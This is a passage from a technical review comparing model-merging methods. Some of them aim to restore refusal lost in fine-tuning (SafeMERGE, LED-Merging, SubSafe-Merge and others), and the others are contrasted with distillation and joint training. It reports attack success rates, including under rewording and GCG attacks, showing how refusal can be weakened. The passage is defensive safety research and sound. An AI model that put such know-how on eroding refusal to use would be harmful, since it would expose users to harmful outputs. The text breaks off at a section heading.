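The results don't prove that harmless fine-tuning moves a model backward along δ, because a push toward refusal could also make up for damage in other directions. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the idea of a safety direction. It uses singular value decomposition to extract a low-rank part of the safety vector and adds only that part to the specialist.

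### MergeAlign: adding the whole chat update

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, don't try to isolate safety. Their method, MergeAlign, starts from the pretrained model and adds two complete task vectors, one from a specialist in some domain and one from the chat model:

θ_merged = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_chat

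Both coefficients are 1, so neither update is scaled down. The merges by Hammoud and colleagues, by contrast, in effect scaled down the chat model's update to make room for the specialist's. Thakkar and colleagues also tried coefficients below 1 and got worse results.

MergeAlign was applied to two public specialist models based on Llama-3-8B, one for medicine and one for finance. The safety columns show the share of safe responses to 659 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

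| Model | Medical score | Safe (medicine) | Financial score | Safe (finance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 51.6 | 22.6% | 68.9 | 22.6% |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3% | 73.2 | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

The merged models were almost as safe as the chat model and scored almost as well as the specialists, but some financial scores fell. On ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the score dropped from the specialist's 74.4 to 67.6. A gain of almost 9 points on another test, where the chat model had already beaten the specialist, offset this loss in the financial average.

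Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP was less safe because interpolating all the weights causes interference. Dilution seems more likely, because their version of SLERP took the middle layers entirely from the specialist, which removed the chat model's update from those layers.

MergeAlign also made the medical specialist much safer than preference tuning did. On a second set of prompts, 99.7% of the merged model's responses were safe, compared with 81.5% after preference tuning on 7,000 examples with LoRA and 89.6% with full fine-tuning. This is unsurprising because a merge inherits all of the chat model's safety training.

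The method doesn't always work. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a coding specialist safer with little loss of performance, but merging a mathematics specialist reduced both its safety and its mathematical ability. Thakkar and colleagues speculate that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. They didn't test this, and coding also requires reasoning.

### Merging a specialist with the chat model it came from

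If the specialist was itself fine-tuned from a chat model, there is an even simpler option. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the two:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_chat + λθ_specialist

The method deliberately shrinks the specialist's update. This works if refusal returns faster than the skill fades, whether or not refusal is located in a particular part of the model.

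Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, three times each. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, including attack success rates on 330 harmful requests. The unmodified chat model complied with 1.2% of them.

| Task | Skill, specialist | Skill, merged | Attack success, specialist | Attack success, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 67.8% | 69.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
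| Medical advice | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Coding | 74.2% | 75.3% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The merged models slightly outperformed the specialists even on the specialists' own tasks, so fine-tuning had probably gone further than those tasks needed. Merging also restored much of the general instruction-following ability that Llama had lost. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were weaker. On the reasoning task, merging lowered its attack success rate from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% for the original chat model.

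Farn and colleagues chose λ by its effect on task performance and ignored safety, which is risky. In their medical results for Llama, the attack success rate on a second set of requests was 0.3% with plain averaging and 5.8% with SLERP, while the skill scores were 0.574 and 0.579. SLERP is nearly identical to averaging for models this similar, so the gap in attack success probably reflects a different choice of λ. Choosing λ for a tiny improvement in skill may have removed most of the method's safety benefit.

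Some models also leave little room for this method. In Mistral, for example, less than half of a mathematics update caused most of the damage to refusals.

### SafeMERGE: blending only some layers

Averaging whole models also dilutes layers that did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to change only the layers where fine-tuning damaged safety. They train a LoRA adapter on safe answers to harmful prompts, which they can reuse for any specialist based on the same chat model. Then they check each layer of the specialist's adapter as follows:

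1. Compute V, the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's, and C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
2. Compute the cosine ρ between the specialist's update ΔW and the product CΔW.
3. If ρ is below a threshold, usually 0.65 to 0.75, replace the update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safety adapter's update. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, so even the changed layers kept most of the specialist's update. SafeMERGE changed 28 of 64 adapter layers in Llama 2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

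Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with other methods on four chat models. For two models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of math problems, the table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the share of harmful responses to a set of direct harmful requests. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data instead of merging models.

| Method | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, harmful | Qwen2.5, accuracy | Qwen2.5, harmful |
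| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| SafeInstruct | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Merge with the whole chat model | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

Models merged with SafeMERGE kept the full gain in mathematics and gave fewer harmful responses than even the original chat models. This is possible because the safety adapter adds safety training that the chat models never had. The comparison somewhat favors SafeMERGE, because Djuhera and colleagues appear to have chosen the safety adapter and the threshold using the same harmful requests on which they report results. The fairest comparison is with SafeInstruct, which uses the same safety data and came fairly close on both models, so a team that can still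 change the fine-tuning data may not need SafeMERGE.

RESTA did much worse here than in its original tests, with a recovery rate below 10% on both models. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't obtain the original harmful dataset and built the safety vector from other data, so the vector's side effects may depend heavily on the data used to build it. Their version of Farn and colleagues' method also seems to differ from the original, because the formula they give adds half of the chat model's weights to the specialist's instead of averaging the two.

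SafeMERGE's test probably doesn't identify the layers that moved away from safety, although Djuhera and colleagues say it catches updates perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. The test scores each layer by the cosine between its update, ΔW, and CΔW. Reversing ΔW also reverses CΔW, so an update toward safety gets the same score as an equal update away from it. The score also can't be negative, because of how C is built.

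The choice of layers seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far they had moved, Llama's accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harmful responses fell only to 17.4%. But most of the benefit may come from blending in a safety adapter, whichever layers are chosen, and changing just eight layers reduced harmful responses substantially. Comparing SafeMERGE with a version that uses the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much its test contributes.

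### LED-Merging: keeping conflicting weights apart

Ma, Liu and colleagues work at the level of single weights, which they call neurons. LED stands for "location, election, disjoint", and the method treats the chat model as a specialist in safety:

1. Location: using sample questions and answers for each specialist's task, score each weight by |θ · ∂L/∂θ|, averaged over the examples. This estimates how much the loss L would change without that weight. Do this for both the specialist and the pretrained model.
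2. Election: keep only the weights with high scores in both models.
3. Disjoint merging: drop any weight that more than one specialist has elected. Add what remains of each task vector to the pretrained model.

The table shows the result of merging three models based on Llama-3-8B. MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems, and MBPP is a programming test.

| Model | Attack success | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
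| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model | 21.5% | 81.1% | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0% | 79.0% | 36.7% | – |
| Coding specialist | 61.3% | – | – | 33.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Model Stock | 23.3% | 52.9% | 15.2% | 47.8% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% | 15.1% | 44.6% |

LED-Merging did far better than task arithmetic on every measure, but it was close to Model Stock, a much simpler method. Its advantage over Model Stock was clearer on a second set of harmful requests, where its attack success rate was 10.4% compared with 17.8%. However, the merged model was much worse at mathematics than the chat model that went into it, so someone who wanted a safe model that is good at mathematics would have done better not to merge.

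In an experiment with a Mistral chat model and a mathematics specialist, the third step reduced the merged model's attack success rate from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also reduced its GSM8K score from 72.9% to 50.3%. The chat model alone scored 50.2% on GSM8K, so protecting refusal removed almost all of the improvement on this test. This would be expected if safety and mathematics rely on many of the same weights, as Ma, Liu and colleagues found in the Llama models, because separating the two would then remove much of what the specialist learned.

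The 16.0% is also suspiciously low, because the two original models complied with 54.7% and 46.0% of the same requests. The merge may have strengthened refusal, but it may also have made the model less able to give any useful answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues recognize this problem in other merges and leave out safety scores for models that no longer follow instructions.

### SubSafe-Merge: testing the assumption

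SubSafe-Merge, which Ma and colleagues developed alongside SkillSafe-Bench, depends most directly on refusal having a location. It uses the safety subspace that they estimated from a chat model and a public copy without refusals. If the columns of a matrix U are the k main directions for one layer, the method merges specialists with

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i(τ_i − UUᵀτ_i)

The term UUᵀτ_i is the part of the task vector that lies in the safety subspace. Removing it should stop the specialist from changing refusal while leaving the rest of its update intact. The specialist's overlap with the subspace is the share ‖UUᵀτ_i‖²/‖τ_i‖², which anyone with the weights can compute without running the model.

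The overlap was about 0.001 for specialists in mathematics, coding, medicine, finance and law. This is roughly what chance would produce, since a random update to a layer with 4,096 outputs would have an expected overlap of k/4,096, or 0.002 for k = 8. The overlap was 0.99 for a specialist with its refusals removed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is high partly because the subspace came from a model whose makers had removed refusals in the same way.

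SubSafe-Merge worked well on such specialists. Merging one into Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 0.6 gave an attack success rate of 46%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced it to 18%, slightly below the original chat model's 20%. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 80%. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 18% on Llama and from 59% to 48% on Mistral, and both final rates were about the same as the original chat model's.

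Ma and colleagues then tested specialists that had lost their refusals in other ways. The table shows static attack success rates for merges into Qwen2.5-7B.

| Specialist | Overlap | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals removed, same procedure | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusals removed, different procedure | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
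| Made unsafe by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The most important result is in the last row, where the specialist complied with 63% of harmful requests before the merge but had the same overlap as a harmless mathematics specialist. SubSafe-Merge found almost nothing to remove, and the merged model stayed about as unsafe as before. The Alpaca result also matters because harmless training on general instructions is probably closer to what happens in real deployments than deliberate removal of refusals.

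Ma and colleagues also measured the overlap of six public models whose makers had tried to remove refusal. Five complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests, but their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. The sixth was about as safe as the original chat model and had an overlap of 0.003, so no cutoff would separate it from the other five. Testing a specialist with harmful requests before merging is therefore a better screen, and Ma and colleagues agree that it is more sensitive.

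These results contradict the strong form of the assumption. The estimated subspace captures one way a model can lose refusal, but fine-tuning can also remove refusal in other ways. A better estimate, perhaps based on many unsafe models, might capture more of them. But if safety and usefulness are as entangled as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports, a larger subspace would also contain more of the specialists' skills, and removing it would do more damage.

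Removing whole layers instead of directions gave almost the same result. Ma and colleagues tested a simplified version of SafeMERGE, which deletes a layer's update if too much of it lies in the safety subspace. This version deleted 57 of 339 updates and brought the attack success rate to 17%. But the test used the specialist with an overlap of 0.99, where the harmful layers were easy to identify. It also left out the safety adapter, so it is weak evidence about SafeMERGE as published.

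### What each method requires

None of these methods needs access to a model's internal activations, though LED-Merging needs gradients. *SafeMERGE* describes comparing activations in its introduction, but its formulas use only weights. The methods differ more in the additional models and data they need.

| Method | Other models needed | Data needed | Safety tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RESTA | An unsafe copy of the chat model | Harmful questions with answers | Fixed prompts |
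| MergeAlign | The pretrained model and a chat model based on it | None | Fixed prompts |
| Farn and colleagues | The chat model | Task examples to choose λ | Fixed prompts |
| SafeMERGE | The pretrained model, the chat model and a safety adapter | 100 to 2,500 safety examples | Fixed prompts |
| LED-Merging | The pretrained model and the chat model | Examples for safety and every skill | Fixed prompts |
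| SubSafe-Merge | The chat model and a copy without refusals | None | Fixed prompts and attacks |

Five of the six methods therefore have no evidence of robustness against someone who rewords requests, and the results for the sixth, SubSafe-Merge, are discouraging. In the test with six wordings of each request, the repaired Qwen merge complied with 76% of requests, the same as the original chat model. Under the GCG attack, the repaired Mistral merge complied with 66%, compared with 68% before the repair and 50% for the original chat model. Restoring a good static score doesn't make a fragile chat model robust, and it may not undo all the damage from the merge.

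The main results for these methods also don't include how often the models refuse harmless requests. This matters most for RESTA and SafeMERGE, which push a model toward refusal and could make it refuse too often.

All of these experiments except those with LED-Merging added only one specialist at a time. A company with a dozen deployed copies could repair each copy before merging or repair the merged model afterward. With RESTA and plain averaging, the order makes no difference, because adding γδ to every copy also adds γδ to their average. The order can matter for SafeMERGE, since a layer's update may pass the test in each copy and fail it after averaging, or the other way around. Repairing the merged model is less work, and only that option can also correct damage from the merge.

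## Whether merging can replace further training

Instead of merging specialists, developers can train one more model, either on all the specialists' tasks together or on feedback from the specialists. Merging has matched this training when the specialists had stayed close to their base model and researchers tuned the merge coefficients on examples from every task. Under other conditions, merging has lost half or more of what the specialists learned. Several developers now train instead of merging, and some of the newest methods merge first and then train.

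### The recovery rate

The recovery rate counts only a combined model's gains over the base model. If S_b is a model's score on benchmark b, the rate is

Σ (S_b(combined) − S_b(base)) / Σ (S_b(best specialist) − S_b(base))

where both sums run over the benchmarks in the specialists' own fields. If the base model scores 50, the specialist 80 and the merged model 74, the recovery rate is 80%, even though the merged model has 92.5% of the specialist's score. The rate exceeds 100% if the combined model beats the specialists, and it is negative if the combined model does worse than the base model.

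*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which gives large gains more influence than small ones. Other researchers calculate a rate for each field and average them. For one combined model in *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the average over five fields is 86.9%, while dividing the total gains gives about 95%. Recovery rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. The rate also does not measure damage outside the specialists' fields, so Xie and colleagues report that damage separately.

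### Three ways to train a combined model

In this comparison, joint training means a single run of reinforcement learning on all the tasks. It doesn't require separate specialist models, but changing one task may mean retuning the whole run.

The other two methods are forms of distillation, in which a student model learns from the specialists. The student usually starts as a copy of the base model. In the simpler form, each specialist answers questions in its own field, a filter keeps the correct answers, and the student learns to imitate them through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student therefore trains only on text the specialists wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can put it in a situation its training never covered.

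On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch:

1. The student answers a question itself. If it is an agent, it carries out the whole task in a live environment.
2. The specialist for that field reads the student's answer and calculates, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities p toward the specialist's probabilities q by reducing Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), a sum over all possible tokens v. The sum is zero when the two models agree.
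4. The updated student answers new questions, and the process repeats.

Merging has no step like this, because nothing in the arithmetic checks how the merged model behaves.

In theory, learning from the specialists' own text can be enough. Xie and colleagues prove that the student's success rate differs from the specialist's by at most √(L/2), where L is the total divergence between the two models over a complete answer, measured on the specialist's text. If L is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. But for a 1,000-token answer, this requires an average divergence of 0.00002 per token. The bound shows that early mistakes needn't be fatal, but it probably has little bearing on real models.

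### Merging with tuned coefficients

Xie and colleagues tested all of these methods on four base models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they trained two sets of three specialists by reinforcement learning. The first set specialized in mathematics, following precise instructions and querying databases. The second set were agents for household tasks in a text game, online shopping and database queries. The agents' skills overlap more than those in the first set, since all three agents have to act over many steps. The table shows the recovery rates.

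| Base model | Specialists | Merging | Joint training | Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | On-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Different skills | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| | Three agents | 88.3% | 101.9% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Different skills | 99.7% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| | Three agents | 77.6% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Different skills | 101.8% | 103.5% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
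| | Three agents | 86.8% | 102.6% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Different skills | 98.9% | 102.3% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| | Three agents | 99.0% | 100.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Merging averaged 96.6% for the specialists with different skills and 87.9% for the agents. The three kinds of training averaged about 97% to 99% on both sets. Joint training beat merging in seven of the eight cases, although in three of those the gap was about the size of the variation between runs.

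Xie and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models, because it averaged 99.0% for Qwen3-8B and 87.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence is thin. With different skills, the models with 3 and 4 billion weights recovered slightly more than the one with 8 billion. With the agents, the smallest model did better than both of them. The models also come from different families and generations.

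These results depended on a careful choice of coefficients. Xie and colleagues screened eleven merging methods, tuned the most promising ones on held-out questions, and kept the setting with the highest score in its weakest field. In seven of the eight cases, the chosen setting used task arithmetic with a separate coefficient for each specialist. A more elaborate method for reducing interference did best in only one case.

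For Qwen3-8B, the chosen coefficients were 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7 for the different skills, and 1.25, 0.95 and 0.8 for the agents. On the held-out questions, both merges recovered about 106% of the gains, while plain averages, with a coefficient of one third for each specialist, recovered 54% and 50%. Since the task vectors worked well together at nearly full strength, most of the loss in the plain averages came from dilution. This fits the earlier finding that specialists trained by reinforcement learning interfere relatively little.

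Smaller models show much more interference. With all three coefficients at 1, merging Qwen3-1.7B's specialists in different skills gave a recovery rate of −100% in mathematics, which means the merged model was as far below the base model as the mathematics specialist was above it. A coefficient of 1 causes no dilution, so all of this loss came from interference. With coefficients of 0.7, the recovery rate was 46%.

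The agents trained from Qwen3.5-4B interfered even at moderate strength. With coefficients of 0.7, the merged model recovered about 80% of the gains in household tasks and shopping, but its recovery rate for database queries was −117%. A plain average recovered 72% for database queries but only 37% for household tasks and 17% for shopping. The setting chosen from the 32 tried recovered between 74% and 89% in each field. A search doesn't always find a good compromise. Xie and colleagues tried 64 settings for the merge of Ministral's agents, and it still had the lowest recovery rate in the table.

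### Losses outside the specialists' fields

On benchmarks outside the specialists' fields, scores fell by an average of 2.7 points after merging, 1.1 after joint training, 2.5 after on-policy distillation and 3.6 after fine-tuning on the specialists' answers.

Individual losses were much larger. Merging the three agents trained from Qwen3.5-4B cut accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, from 68.1% to 46.5%. Joint training barely changed it, at 67.4%. Distillation lowered it by a similar amount to merging, to 53.3% with the on-policy form and 48.7% with fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. So joint training seems to have preserved mathematical ability better than any method that combined finished specialists, at least for this model. The recovery rate doesn't include this loss, because mathematics wasn't one of the agents' skills.

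Merging also changed Qwen3-8B's weights least on average and had the smallest effect on answer length. When the models being combined had different skills, merging made answers 3% longer, while the various forms of distillation made them 23% to 29% shorter. A user would probably notice a change in style after distillation even if the scores stayed the same.

### What each method costs

Calculating a merge takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The larger cost is testing candidate coefficients on graphics processors, which Xie and colleagues don't total. For Qwen3-8B, the complete training runs cost:

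| Specialists | Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | On-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different skills | 25.9 GPU-hours | 383.3 GPU-hours |
| Three agents | 18.0 GPU-hours | 415.8 GPU-hours |

On-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as much computing as fine-tuning for almost the same recovery rate. The student spent at least 86% of the distillation time writing answers and acting in its environments. The comparison leaves out the GPU time the specialists needed to write answers, 13.6 hours for the different skills and 45.3 for the agents. Adding all of that time to fine-tuning reduces the ratio to about 10 for the different skills and 7 for the agents, though several training runs can share one set of answers.

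Earlier papers reported a large advantage for on-policy distillation over supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues repeated four of these comparisons, using better learning rates and only correct answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage shrank every time. In one comparison on household tasks, the published success rates were 28.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 63.1% for on-policy distillation. In the repeat, they were 75.2% and 78.0%. Supervised fine-tuning, the form of distillation that needs less computing, is thus a serious alternative to merging, and a company with enough computing for one modest training run has an option besides merging and a compute-heavy pipeline.

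The methods also differ in the data they need. Joint training needs every task and a way to grade the answers. On-policy distillation needs questions from every field, but not the correct answers. Merging can be done without data, but the merges that did well in this study used several hundred held-out questions from each field to choose their coefficients.

Distillation, unlike merging, doesn't require the student to have the same architecture as the specialists. Xie and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on answers from agents with 8 billion weights. It recovered 99.3% of the agents' gains, but its scores outside their fields fell by 14.8 points.

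### A much worse result from averaged checkpoints

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, found that merging lost most of the skill of a customer service agent. They trained specialist versions of Qwen3-8B-Base for mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service and following instructions. In the customer service test, an agent handles requests to an online shop by looking up and changing records under the shop's rules. The specialist succeeded in 33.2% of these retail tasks, and the merged model in 11.8%.

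However, the merge didn't combine independent specialists. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the four subjects in sequence, saved a checkpoint after each stage, and averaged the four checkpoints. If the stages changed the weights by d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, the checkpoints are θ_base + d₁, θ_base + d₁ + d₂, and so on, and their average is

θ_base + d₁ + ¾d₂ + ½d₃ + ¼d₄

The average therefore keeps all of the mathematics update but only half of the customer service update and a quarter of the instruction-following update. Dilution alone could explain much of the loss on retail tasks, but not the loss in mathematics, which probably came from interference. In the original sequence, the customer service stage had cut mathematics accuracy from 23.3% to 6.0%, and the average still contains half of that stage's update.

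The table compares the average with other models from the same study. The last column gives recovery rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail | Instructions | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 6.5% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 25.8% | 49.9% | 33.2% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Average of the checkpoints | 14.8% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 74.6% | 56% |
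| Last checkpoint in the sequence | 10.2% | 33.5% | 29.6% | 84.8% | 71% |
| Last checkpoint, then on-policy distillation | 21.3% | 45.2% | 27.7% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Last checkpoint, then fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 22.3% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 61% |
| Base model, then fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 20.0% | 48.0% | 10.1% | 57.3% | 53% |

Distillation scored far higher than merging on the retail tasks, but it started from the last checkpoint, which already succeeded in 29.6% of them, so it had to preserve that skill rather than teach it, and it kept most of it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the specialists' answers, the model reached only 10.1% on retail tasks, slightly below the merge. These particular skills are therefore hard to combine by fine-tuning as well as by merging.

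The two studies also disagree less than their main results suggest. The 56% for averaged checkpoints is close to the 50% and 54% that plain averages recovered for Xie and colleagues' model of the same size. Xie and colleagues got much higher figures by raising the coefficients until they added up to 2.5 or 3. Wang and colleagues tried seven sets of weights, but each set added up to 1, so giving one skill more weight always meant giving the others less. Giving the customer service checkpoint a weight of 0.6 raised the retail score to 17.6% but cut the search score to 16.3%.

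The training methods also differed. Xie and colleagues trained their specialists only with reinforcement learning, while the search and customer service stages in *ACLArena* began with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that these supervised updates were typically 3 to 7 times as large as the reinforcement learning ones, so the supervised updates probably interfered more.

The 11.8% is also somewhat uncertain. In the test of different weights, an equal average of the four checkpoints succeeded in only 3.6% of retail tasks, while one that also included the base model succeeded in 11.1%. Such a large difference is surprising, because adding the base model shrinks the total update by only a fifth. The 11.8% looks more like the result of the average that includes the base model, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an average of the four checkpoints.

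### Specialists far from their base model

The most difficult test of merging used independent specialists that had moved far from their shared starting model. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) started with a model of 35 billion weights and trained six specialists from it, using large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A plain average that included the starting model recovered 24.1% of the specialists' gains, task arithmetic recovered 37.1%, and TIES recovered 42.3%.

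Ordinary training did no better. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7%, although it had worked well for Xie and colleagues. Basic on-policy distillation recovered 30.0%. Distance from the starting point therefore seems to make both merging and distillation harder.

These percentages exaggerate the differences. The specialists averaged only 3.6 points more than the starting model (73.7 compared with 70.1), so one point of score equals 28 points of recovery rate. TIES beat the plain average by just 0.65 points of score. Liang and colleagues also used fixed merging settings, so searching for better ones might have recovered more.

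Averaging the specialists' weights preserves some skills much better than others. Liang and colleagues moved the weights in small steps from the starting model toward each specialist. Understanding of business questions improved early, and the plain average kept 74% of that gain. General reasoning and multi-step business tasks hardly improved until the weights were close to the specialist's, and the plain average did worse than the starting model on both. A single coefficient for all the specialists is unlikely to suit such different skills.

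Copies that have learned separately for months could well resemble these specialists more than those of Xie and colleagues, especially if they learned from written corrections. Before choosing a method, a company could check this by measuring the length of each task vector and testing how quickly each skill weakens as its coefficient is lowered.

### What developers do

Developers with large computing budgets often choose distillation. Xie and colleagues list three models from 2026, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, whose developers used on-policy distillation from several specialists. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash were instead trained with supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers.

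KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains why its coding model combines five specialists through on-policy distillation instead of merging. The report argues that averaging and task arithmetic disrupt structures that a specialist's skill depends on, often causing a "see-saw effect" in which improving one field makes another worse. It says supervised training on one field after another has a similar problem. The report gives no measurements to support this, but the weight tests in *ACLArena* show the same pattern.

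These choices are weak evidence about merging itself. A large developer owns all the training questions and can afford the computing, so it has little reason to accept even a small loss of skill from merging. A company whose customers won't share their data can't train one model on all of it, so it may have more reason to accept that loss.

Merging and distillation can also be combined. Wang and colleagues cite Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights released by Rio de Janeiro's city government. According to its documentation, its developers merged two existing models and then improved the result through on-policy distillation from a stronger model.

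### Merging before distillation

On-policy distillation depends heavily on the student model's initial behavior, because the student trains only on text it generates itself. If the student never produces a useful sequence of actions, the specialist model cannot reinforce that sequence. Merging gives the student some of the specialists' behavior before this training begins.

Liang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the 32 most likely tokens under the student and under each specialist at every position. Starting from the plain average of the models instead of the original model increased the share of tokens in common for all six specialists, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. With the rest of their method unchanged, it also raised the recovery rate after distillation from 71.4% to 91.3%. General reasoning still lagged behind, so they averaged in the specialist for it and trained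 briefly again, which brought the rate to 97.0%. This second stage took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 550 for the first.

Kim and colleagues merge repeatedly during distillation. They start from the average of five specialists. After every 25 training updates, they test the student in each field and, where it lags, add 0.3 times the task vector of that field's specialist. They tested this method on models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. The table shows the larger model's recovery rates, averaged over the fields.

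| Method | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- |
| Distillation from the base model | 42.8% |
| Distillation from the plain average | 53.8% |
| Short supervised training, then distillation | 59.0% |
| All merging at the start, then distillation | 79.0% |
| Repeated merging during distillation | 86.9% |
| Distillation first, merging afterward | 23.3% |

The last three methods used the same total coefficients, so the timing of the merge matters a great deal. Distillation after an earlier merge can repair the interference, but no distillation follows a merge at the end. A late merge may also overshoot, because it adds the full task vectors to a student that has already moved toward the specialists.

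Most of the improvement from repeated merging was in the use of software tools, which the specialist had learned through supervised training. Distillation from the base model raised the tool-use success rate only from 5.3% to 7.9%. Repeated merging raised it to 69.3%, slightly above the specialist's 66.7%.

A merged model's test scores are a poor guide to its value as a starting point for further training. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a student that began with short supervised training was initially better at using tools than one that began with a merge, but was worse after distillation. A team that rejects a merged model because it scores badly may therefore be discarding a good starting point.

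The coefficients can also be part of the training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *P2-MOPD*, write each weight matrix of the student as

W = B + Σ α_i τ_i

where B and the coefficients α_i both change during distillation, while the task vectors τ_i stay fixed. A small change to one coefficient moves the whole matrix toward or away from a specialist. For a model with 1.7 billion weights and four specialists, this recovered 94.7% of the gains, compared with 80.9% for ordinary distillation from the same merge. Training the coefficients alone did much worse. This agrees with the earlier finding that changing coefficients can't reach many of the weights that a little further training finds.

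These results suggest that merging is more useful as preparation for further training than as a replacement for it. Most of them come from researchers testing their own methods, and all of them require questions from every specialist model's field.

### Alignment aims and refusal

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares merging with joint training as ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict because a model trained to be more helpful may also help with harmful requests. The study compares three ways of mixing training data for all three aims with twelve ways of merging models trained for separate aims. It also introduces a new merging method, a variation on TSV-Merge that chooses how many pieces of each layer's update to keep and how much weight to give each model in that layer.

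The new merging method did 2% to 5% better than mixing data and 1% to 3% better than earlier merging methods. Merging therefore seems at least competitive with joint training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the margins are small, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. An average over the three aims also can't show whether a merged model still refuses dangerous requests, since a gain in helpfulness or honesty can hide a loss in harmlessness.

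Neither Xie and colleagues nor *ACLArena* measured refusal. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, instruction following, general knowledge, search and agentic tasks, so a merged model that recovers 99% of the specialists' gains could still have lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Distillation and joint training carry a similar risk, because training on harmless tasks can also weaken refusal. It isn't known which method best preserves refusal.

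Developers can reduce this risk by adding safety training after combining the specialists. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft followed distillation with a short stage of reinforcement learning aimed at safety and at avoiding needless refusals. The typical pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe also ends with safety training, although they didn't carry out that stage. A company that merges models to avoid further training would have to skip this step or restore refusal by merging as well.

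## Merging contradictory and context-bound lessons from different deployments

Copies of a model that work for different customers may learn things that contradict each other, and experiments on merging have rarely tested this. The case for merging such copies depends on five premises:

1. The copies share a base model.
2. Each copy's task vector contains the lesson it learned.
3. Adding the task vectors preserves each lesson.
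4. Each lesson stays confined to the context where the copy learned it.
5. The merged model still refuses harmful requests.

These premises are plausible when the copies have learned separate skills. But when two customers want opposite behavior in the same situation, one model can satisfy both only if its behavior depends on which customer it is serving. Training each copy separately does little to teach this dependence.

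### What a deployed copy's task vector contains

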